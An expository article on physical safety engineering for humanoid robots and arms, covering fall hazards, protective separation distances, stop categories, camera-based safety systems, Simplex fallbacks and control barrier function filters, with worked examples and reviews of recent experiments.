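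*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events into twelve accident types. Falls onto people were the most common, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts don't show how often falls happen per hour of use or how severe the injuries are. Makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, although the kick in Xiangyang had happened months earlier.

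Research on softer falls has mostly aimed to protect the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), soft protectors on a falling humanoid reduced the surface area under more than 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres. That threshold, equal to 1,000 N per square centimetre, is fourteen times the impact limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the chest muscle. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller to fall protectively. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it reduced the peak force against the ground by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. The controller needs working software and powered motors, so it cannot help after a software crash or a power cut.

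IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable at rest. ISO is still drafting a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. For now, distance is the surest protection. A robot 1.9 metres tall can fall on anyone within about two metres. A factory can keep people further away than that, but a person being served by a robot in a kitchen has to stand within arm's reach.

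## Detecting people and stopping in time

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot detects an approaching person early enough to stop before contact. This method can protect people from machines that are much too heavy or strong to be made safe by limiting contact force, but only if the sensor, computer and brakes can detect the person and stop the machine within a second or two. The method is harder to use with walking robots because they can fall over while stopping.

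### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, the specification that set the contact-force limits, gives the protective separation distance as a sum of six terms, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for a hand or foot that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

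If the person walks at speed v_h, the robot approaches at v_r, and the robot needs a time T_r to react and T_s to stop, the first three terms are:

S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s)

S_r = v_r T_r

S_s = ½ v_r T_s

The last line assumes even braking, so the robot's average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. If the system doesn't measure how fast the person is moving, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

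The distances below are illustrative. In the first case the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in 0.5 seconds, and the three margins C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 metres. Each of the other cases changes one thing.

| Case | Person's approach (m) | Robot's travel while reacting (m) | Robot's travel while stopping (m) | Margins (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops in 0.5 s | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
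| Same robot and brakes at half the speed | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Same robot, person running at 3 m/s | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Robot halts in 0.5 s but is stable only after 2 s | 3.52 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| Robot brakes evenly over 2 s | 3.52 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 5.5 |

In the first case, the person's own walking accounts for more than half the distance, so stopping time matters a lot. A humanoid that halts within half a second may still take two seconds in total to settle into a stable pose. Nobody should reach it before then, because it could topple or take another step, and this more than doubles the distance to 4.4 metres. The reach of a fall adds almost two metres more for a robot 1.9 metres tall.

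Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. A scanner at shin height detects legs, and an adult's outstretched hand can be more than half a metre ahead of them, so margins of 0.2 metres would be too small. The assumed walking speed suits adults at work better than children. If a child ran towards it at 3 m/s, the humanoid that needs two seconds would have to start stopping 7.5 metres away. Few kitchens have even 4.4 metres of clear floor.

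A fixed arm needs far less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to the UR10e, which can react in four thousandths of a second and stop in a tenth of a second, and gets 0.24 metres before any allowance for the sensor. The example uses the arm's top speed of 5 m/s but allows only 5 centimetres for braking. Braking at a constant rate from that speed would take 25 centimetres, bringing the total to 0.44 metres, which is still a tenth of the distance for the slow-settling humanoid.

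Slowing down early is one way to save space. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the controller keeps adjusting the robot's speed to the person's position and movement. Many factory cells use a simpler system with two zones around the robot. The robot slows when a person is in the outer zone and stops when a person is in the inner one.

A larger inner zone lets the robot move faster, but passers-by trigger more needless stops, so the best size depends on who walks past. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded people's movements around two working factory cells over several shifts. They replayed these paths against different zone sizes and counted the stops each would have caused. In one cell, the protective distance could shrink from 1.74 to 1.44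 metres, and output across the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are too few to predict the gain elsewhere. Needless stops also matter for safety because they give staff a reason to bypass the safeguard.

### Stopping without falling over

EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it once the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards.

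A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, suits most machines, but a humanoid's joints give way without power and it falls. Machine safety standards assume that switching a machine off makes it harmless, but a humanoid is safe only while its balance software keeps working. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

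Cutting power is also easy to make reliable. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power and together fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, which is better than level e requires. Nobody has established such a figure for the software that brings a humanoid to a balanced stop.

A sudden halt can tip a walking robot over, so braking harder doesn't solve the problem of stopping in time. The stopping time also depends on when in the stride the command arrives. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down in the right place first. The separation distance therefore has to be long enough for a stop commanded at the worst moment in the stride.

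Ding and colleagues measured how long it takes to detect a person and stop a Unitree G1 that was moving small cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side of the work area, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. Detection, processing and transmission took about a tenth of a second. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, for a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. That total assumes the usual radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With the longer delay, the total is about 1.3 seconds, during which a person can walk two metres.

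They also cut the connection in four ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is a good result for a consumer-grade onboard computer, but twelve successes in a row don't rule out a one-in-five chance of failure.

It is unclear which category such a stop belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the motors stay on after the robot has halted, which fits category 2 at least as well. The category matters because ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, accepts only categories 0 and 1. To comply, a walking robot would have to reach a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before its motors switch off.

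Arm movements can also make a stop unsafe. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, gave a G1 a stop routine that returns it to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. In a simulator, they triggered the routine at thousands of moments during a task in which the robot picks up and delivers an object. Stopping caused a fall or collision in about 28% of evenly sampled moments, usually because an arm struck an object on its way to the final position. The routine ignored the robot's surroundings, so one that accounted for them should be safer.

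The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before it reached a state where stopping was no longer safe. On five new recordings from a real G1, the network recognised 94% of the unsafe moments but also raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 89% to 75% when the floor had more grip than usual.

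A stricter setting raised that accuracy above 99% in simulation, but with false alarms in 38% of safe moments. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, a grade on another industrial scale that roughly corresponds to level d. The argument is weak because a percentage of simulated moments isn't a failure rate in use, and it leaves out the hardware and the simulator's errors. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, concluded later in 2026 that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

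Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to stop each action and test it by withdrawing the robot's permission to continue at random points. This is sensible advice for robots in general. A humanoid with empty hands can sit down, but one carrying boiling water or supporting a patient needs a different way to stop.

### How Agility's Digit learned to stop

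The American company Agility Robotics has worked through many of these problems with its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, a remote stop button was Digit's only safety function until the robot's third generation. Someone had to watch the robot, recognise the danger and press the button in time.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. Safety no longer depended on a watchful person, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over when it lost its connection to the controller. The company next put the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off, including when communication fails.

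The heise online article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the new controller's safety functions meet level d. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* also lists a protocol for sending safety signals reliably between the robot's components. A level d controller should issue the stop command dependably, but the grade doesn't cover the balance software that determines whether the robot then stays on its feet.

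Agility did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, so it put each deployed Digit inside a workcell. The barriers take up a lot of space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 (presumably feet).

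Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without the walls. It monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the robot's weight as 284 pounds (129 kilograms). Sitting down makes sense for a robot that heavy because it lowers its center of mass and may bring it to a pose that needs no power to hold.

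A robot without walls still needs clear space around it. If Digit 5 needed the 4.4 metres in the example above, the circle around it would cover 61 square metres, more than three times the area of Diez's workcell. Unlike the floor of a workcell, people could use that space whenever the robot was elsewhere or already seated. But in a busy aisle, people might enter the circle so often that the robot would spend much of its day seated.

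*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. At a blind corner, a person may already be inside the protective distance when the robot's sensors first detect them, however fast its computer is. To stop in time, the robot would have to slow down at every corner or get information from sensors elsewhere in the building.

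Outside inspectors have so far approved only an earlier version of Digit. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the robot passed a field inspection by an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory at an online retailer's warehouse. OSHA's recognition applies to the laboratory, not the robot, and the inspection covered one site. Digit 5's ability to work without barriers has only been announced. Koetsier gives mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability, and ISO has not yet finished the standard for robots of this type.

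Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits accumulated those hours behind barriers, so they are weak evidence of how well the new robot detects people. They would also be too few, because even with no dangerous failures, 65,000 hours would only show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. Showing in the same way that failures are rare enough for even the weak end of level d takes three million hours.

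### When a trained model does the detecting

A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both, which is inconvenient but safe. A model that recognises people in camera images lets the robot keep working next to the pallet. But it also introduces a new kind of error, in which the model classifies a person as something else and the robot keeps moving.

Performance levels don't include such errors. Suppose a warehouse robot encounters 20 people an hour and its model misses one in 10,000. It would miss someone every 500 hours. Level d permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is 2,000 times rarer. The two rates aren't quite equivalent, because a miss lasts for one encounter, while a failed sensor stays failed until somebody notices. But a model that detects 99.99% of people can still be far too unreliable to protect them by itself.

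Taking many images helps less than it seems to, because consecutive images are nearly identical. At 30 images a second, a robot with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds has six images in which to detect a person. If the model missed a person in 1% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in all six only once in a trillion times. But a person crouching behind a box in one image is still crouching there in the next, and the model is likely to miss them again.

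Performance can also change after testing. A model trained in a bright warehouse may do worse in a dim one or in steam. Over the years workers get new uniforms and lenses get dirty, so accuracy can drift even if the software stays the same.

Standards bodies are writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on the use of AI in safety functions, to address these problems. Agility Robotics, which contributes to the work, wants the specification to rest on two principles. The first is that developers should measure how often a model fails, identify the causes and manage the remaining risk. The second is that they should then monitor the robots in use for underperformance, unanticipated conditions and drift.

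Both principles are sound but hard to put into practice. A measured failure rate applies only to people and places like those in the test data, so a model that does well on adults in safety vests may do badly on a toddler in a costume. Monitoring can also overlook failures, because when a model misses somebody and no accident follows, its log shows an empty floor. A manufacturer can find such misses only by checking the model's output against another source, such as a second type of sensor or recordings that people have reviewed.

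Another option is to keep the trained model out of the safety function. Bajrami and colleagues used theirs only to recommend a better zone, which a safety engineer then reviewed. An ordinary laser scanner still stopped the robot. A detection error could make the recommendation worse but could not disable the scanner. The factories would not have allowed the cameras in otherwise. This approach is not available to a robot that must tell people from objects to work among them.

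### Cameras in the building and an isolated decision unit

NVIDIA supplies the computer that runs person detection in Digit 5. It also offers a wider robot safety system called Halos. One part, which NVIDIA calls "outside-in safety", uses cameras mounted around a building to supplement the robot's own sensors. For example, a camera above an aisle can detect a person around a corner whom the robot can't yet see.

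Perception software tracks people and vehicles across the cameras and converts their positions into events, such as a worker entering a marked area. A separate monitor checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. Another program combines the events from different cameras, passes on those that meet a confidence threshold and discards any that arrive too late. The results go to a decision unit, which can slow the robot, stop it or mute its onboard safeguards.

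The decision unit runs on a part of the chip with its own power supply, clock and connections, so a crash in the AI software should not affect it. Its program is a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for switching between them. Engineers can check every rule, as they can with a conventional safety controller. But isolation doesn't protect the unit from incorrect information. If the perception software reports an empty floor when somebody is standing there, the decision unit will follow its rules and let the robot keep moving.

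The monitor reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. When the lights fail or steam covers a lens, the monitor raises an alert and the decision unit turns the robot's onboard safeguards back on. But a worker in dark overalls lying beside a dark pallet can still go undetected in an otherwise normal image. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that predicts when an object detector has missed something important. Its ethics statement lists false negatives among the limitations, so this check can also miss things.

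The confidence threshold and the time limit are reasonable ways to prevent false alarms, but they can also make the software drop an uncertain or late report that a worker has entered the area, which is the one message the system must not lose. The robot may then continue as though the area were empty. A safer design would permit fast movement only while fresh reports keep confirming that the area is clear, and would slow the robot when those reports stop. NVIDIA lets developers customise this logic, so an installation's safety depends partly on their choices.

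NVIDIA describes the isolated part of the chip as "SIL 3 capable", meaning it is suitable for a system of that grade, which is roughly equivalent to level e. The complete robot still needs its own assessment. NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have integrated Halos, and an independent agency then decides on final certification. Agility is using the laboratory to prepare Digit for certification. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has also arranged for sensing from outside the robot and a hand-held stop pendant through FORT Robotics.

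### Muting a forklift's safeguards in a trailer

NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its onboard sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. External cameras therefore monitor the loading area and a virtual line across the trailer's entrance. When the forklift is inside and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision unit mutes the onboard safety system so the forklift can work at full speed. If a worker steps into the area or the monitor detects a problem with the images, the unit turns the onboard system back on.

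There is a good case for doing this. A safeguard that keeps stopping the forklift for a wall isn't protecting anyone when it does so, and someone may have to walk into the trailer to restart the machine. Many of the workers killed by robots in American factories died while clearing a jam or tracing a fault, so fewer false stops could mean fewer people in dangerous places.

NVIDIA says the arrangement provides "more reliable safety coverage" than onboard sensors alone. That is plausible while both systems are active, because the cameras can detect people whom the forklift's sensors can't. During muting, however, the cameras replace the onboard system, so the forklift is only as safe as the camera system. NVIDIA gives no measured rate of missed people for the cameras to compare with the onboard sensors' rate. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept, which is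 a useful check on the design but doesn't show how often the cameras would miss someone in a particular warehouse.

The loading area must also be large enough for the system to react. Suppose the forklift is reversing out of the trailer at 1.5 m/s, the cameras and software need 0.8 seconds to restore the onboard safeguards and start the brakes, and the forklift then takes one second to stop. With the same margins as before, the separation formula gives a separation distance of 5.0 metres. If the monitored area extends only three metres from the trailer, a worker can walk into the forklift's path before it stops, even if every component works as designed.

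Missing a worker is most dangerous inside the trailer, where there is little room to step aside. If a worker went in before the forklift, the cargo may hide them from the cameras, and the loading area behind them would be empty. The system would have to keep track that one more person had crossed the line going in than coming out. If it lost count, it would mute the onboard sensors when they were the worker's last protection.

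## Filtering movement commands before they reach the motors

A safety filter corrects individual movement commands rather than stopping the robot. Stopping is a crude remedy for a robot that can fall over while stopping or has to work within arm's reach of someone. Nobody can verify in advance every command that a robot foundation model might produce, but a much smaller program can check each command as it arrives. Engineers worked out this way of supervising an untrusted controller decades before robots ran on such models.

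### Simplex: a monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that rejected a proven improvement because the last change to its code had halted production. Simplex pairs the new, complex controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over when the new one malfunctions. Running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote would not give this protection, because every copy has the same bugs. In demonstrations, the researchers invited audiences to insert bugs into software that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction. They report that the bugs could not degrade the control.

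In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

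A similar system probably saved a pilot in May 2016, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. The untrusted controller in this case was a human, but the monitor works the same way when it is software.

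A Simplex monitor has to measure the robot's state accurately, check it often enough and keep running when the main controller crashes or overloads the processor. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part or make it miss a deadline.

The switching rule must hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. It rejects any command that might take the robot beyond the states from which the fallback can recover and lets all others through, so it doesn't have to judge whether a command is correct. Suppose a wheeled robot moves towards a person at 1 m/s, must stay 0.5 metres away, brakes at 2 m/s² and checks its state ten times a second. It covers 0.1 metres before the next check and 0.25 metres while braking, so the monitor must hand over control by the time the gap is 0.85 metres.

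The fallback has to keep the robot safe starting from any state in which the rule might trigger it. It does not have to do the robot's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out for systems with trained controllers. Braking is usually enough for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid has no equally dependable fallback because stopping can make it fall.

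One response, proposed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), is to check the fallback during operation instead of proving in advance that it always works. A humanoid would then carry out a command only if a prediction showed that it could still stop safely afterwards. That would help, but the prediction would have to be right about balance, friction and nearby objects.

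The fallback also needs a way to return control to the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control forever. A shop robot with this design would stop for good the first time a customer came too close. In newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller resumes once the robot is safe and stable.

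### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the main controller's commands alone until the last moment and then replaces them completely. A filter that uses a control barrier function corrects them gradually. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x, which includes its position and joint angles. The function is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. The safe set consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0, and the filter permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

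dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. Far from the boundary, h is large and can shrink quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and cannot shrink at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

When the main controller proposes a command u₀, the filter finds the nearest permitted command u by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

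Here f describes how the state changes without a command, g describes the effect of a command, and ∇h describes how h varies with the state. The left side of the condition is dh/dt written out. A proposed command that satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. Because the condition is linear in u, an ordinary processor can solve the problem within a few milliseconds.

For example, a robot moving straight towards a stationary person might have to stay at least 0.5 metres away. If x is the gap in metres, then h = x − 0.5. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(x − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when the gap is 1.5 metres, but only up to 0.3 m/s when it is 0.8 metres.

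If the foundation model outputs a command to move at 0.6 m/s towards the person and 0.4 m/s sideways when the gap is 0.8 metres, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A robot that always approached at the maximum allowed speed would lose 63% of its remaining margin every second and never reach the boundary.

The table compares these limits with those for a higher α and with the speeds of the Simplex robot above, which brakes at the last moment. All the speeds are illustrative.

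| Gap to the person (m) | Barrier, α = 1 (m/s) | Barrier, α = 3 (m/s) | Last-moment braking at 2 m/s² (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How the guarantee fails

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot. It carries over to the real machine only if the model is correct, the sensors are accurate, the motors are strong enough to carry out the corrected command, and somebody has defined the forbidden region in advance.

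Filters for legged robots often adjust only the walking speed and direction and rely on other software to move the legs. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes such a filter on a Unitree G1. If completing a stride after a stop command carries the robot 0.3 metres further than the filter's model predicts, it could end up 0.2 metres from a person instead of 0.5. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a filter designed to tolerate such a mismatch on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. The extra tolerance requires the robot to keep further away.

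If a camera overestimates the gap by 0.4 metres, the robot in the example may approach at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s when the true gap is 0.8 metres. It eventually stops only 0.1 metres from the person.

If the person is moving, the filter needs their velocity as well as their position. If they walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.5 metres away, the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.6 m/s. A filter that treats them as stationary would let the robot advance at 1.0 m/s.

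Even small position errors matter for an arm working close to objects. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) moved an object in simulation without updating its position in the filter. The filter kept 82% of its benefit when the object had moved 25 millimetres, but only 28% at 50 millimetres.

With α = 3, the filter permits 3.0 m/s at a gap of 1.5 metres. A robot whose motors brake it at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the person at about 1.7 m/s. The designer has to choose a smaller α or include the braking distance in h. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't crashed yet but has no available command that can prevent the crash.

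In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) observed this failure on a real robot. They rolled balls at a four-legged Unitree Go2 whose filter ignored the limits on how fast the robot could move. The robot avoided 90% of the balls rolled at 1.0 m/s but only 30% of those rolled at 1.5 m/s.

**The forbidden region.** In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the object that the arm must avoid. In six of 624 simulated runs, it chose a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object. The filter also covers only the gripper, wrist and forearm, so the elbow could still hit someone. Even a perfect map of the scene would leave out dangers that depend on context. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife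 is dangerous in a particular situation.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions, for example when a person approaches the robot from the front and there is a wall behind it. In that case, Agarwal's filter logs the problem and lets the original command through, which removes the protection when the robot may need it most. Handing control to a fallback, as Simplex does, would be safer.

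### Three experiments with robot arms

Three recent experiments compare trained controllers with and without a filter. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, used two foundation models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to control a Franka arm as it put a sponge in a basket and closed a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, had a similar arm sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth. Agarwal tested π0.5 on an SO-101, a small arm that placed objects in cups and similar targets while he moved a bottle or box across its path.

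| Experiment | Unsafe runs, no filter | Unsafe runs, with filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Römer and colleagues | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 95 of 120 | 96 of 120 |
| Agarwal | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

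Huang and colleagues count a run as unsafe if there is a collision, and Agarwal counts one as unsafe if there is contact with the object. Römer and colleagues are stricter and count a run as unsafe if the arm ever moves faster than would be safe if it touched the person, even if no contact occurs.

In the experiment with π0.5, the filter prevented every collision but also kept the robot from completing its task in nearly every trial. According to Huang and colleagues, this happened because the filter pushes the arm off the path that the human demonstrators used, and the model then produces poor commands from positions it never encountered in training. When the researchers trained the models on demonstrations that followed several different paths, the success rate with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%.

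The varied training did not make the filter unnecessary. Without the filter, the retrained π0.5 still collided in 20% to 35% of sponge runs, and in 50% to 65% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

Römer and colleagues avoid the mismatch by braking the arm along its intended path instead of pushing it aside. A thousand times a second, their filter calculates everywhere the person could reach while the arm stops. If the next movement and the stop after it are safe, the arm continues. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. This is close to Simplex, with braking as the fallback. On the sorting task, the method completed 80% of runs, compared with 43% for a control barrier function. The method assumes that the person stays below a set speed and that measurement errors stay within known bounds.

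Braking works well for people because they usually move away. It would not have helped in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where the obstacle never moved, so the arm would have waited indefinitely. A home robot probably needs both methods, braking for people and steering around furniture.

The calculation takes little time. Römer and colleagues' calculation took 0.20 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.64 for their barrier function, and 99% of Agarwal's steps took no more than 2.2 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves less than 4 millimetres in 2.2 milliseconds. Perception causes a much longer delay. Agarwal's software updates the object's position every 250 milliseconds, which was enough in his simulations for an object moving at 50 millimetres per second, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.4 metres between updates.

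The sample sizes are far too small to establish reliability. A sorting run took about half a minute. If the other tasks took as long, the 120 safe runs add up to roughly one hour of operation, while demonstrating even the weak end of level d requires three million hours. The counted runs of the feeding task used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a separate demonstration.

These filters also share much of their equipment with the controllers they supervise. Agarwal runs the filter and the foundation model on one laptop processor, and both use images from the same external camera. A computer crash or a blocked lens could therefore disable both, so such a filter is less separate from the controller than Sha requires.

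### Filters that plan ahead and filters that learn

An ordinary barrier function accounts for only the next instant, so it may make a robot back away from a ball when moving sideways would have been better. A predictive filter plans several steps ahead and requires every planned step to satisfy a similar safety condition, but the extra calculation makes it update less often.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a predictive filter to choose the movement and a faster barrier function to make the final correction. They appear to have run about ten trials in each setting.

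| Test | Predictive filter alone | Fast filter alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1 humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Combining the two filters worked at least as well as using either alone in every test. The combination still failed in a fifth of the trials with three balls, which is a poor result if the balls represent children running around a shop.

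Engineers can write a formula for the distance to a wall, but some forbidden states, such as a bag being about to spill, are hard to express that way. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead trains a neural network to compute h from camera images. Without a filter, the robot arm always spilled the bag. With a filter that switched to a fallback at the last moment, the arm could barely move the bag. The learned barrier function is meant to intervene more smoothly. Such filters protect against more kinds of accident, but they lose some of the certainty that made a simple program attractive, because the network may get h wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

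### Caution and usefulness

A lower α or a wider margin makes the robot slower and may stop it from doing its job. How engineers describe the robot's shape also matters. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a G1 could pass through a narrow gap only by turning sideways. A filter that ignored its orientation would have treated the gap as closed and left the robot stuck.

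Protecting more of the robot has a similar drawback. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary objects, extending the filter from the gripper to the wrist and forearm reduced collisions from 31% to 25%. Task success fell from 66% to 62%, though that difference could be due to chance. The arm avoided the object but didn't finish the task in 22% of runs, compared with 1.5% without a filter. An unfinished task is harmless when the robot is holding a sponge, but a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil creates a new hazard.

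Designers sometimes solve the problem by switching the filter off. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a barrier function to keep an arm away from places where it has repeatedly failed, and bypasses it while the arm grasps and carries an object. This is reasonable for a filter meant to improve task success, but if the filter were there to protect people, it would leave them unprotected during a handover.

A limit on impact energy lets the filter stay on when contact is part of the task. Römer and colleagues allow 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 m/s. The lowest limit makes the fork approach the face very slowly, but the robot completed 63% of the feeding runs both with and without the filter.

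## Checking whether an instruction or plan is dangerous

A robot can put a soft toy on a hot stove, hand someone a knife blade first, or bring a patient the wrong medicine without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. A motion filter allows all three actions because the danger depends on what the objects are and who receives them. Researchers at Google DeepMind call protection against such harms semantic safety.

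Whether an instruction is dangerous can depend on the robot's job and surroundings. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a chainsaw, which is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing the table. Developers can't list every such case in advance, so they rely on language models, which have learned a good deal about what hurts people from their training text. The model that plans the robot's actions can do the check itself, or a separate program can inspect each plan before the robot moves.

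### Rules written from imagined accidents

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers add to the start of every request to the model. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. Sermanet and colleagues had AI models write much longer constitutions based on pictures of everyday scenes.

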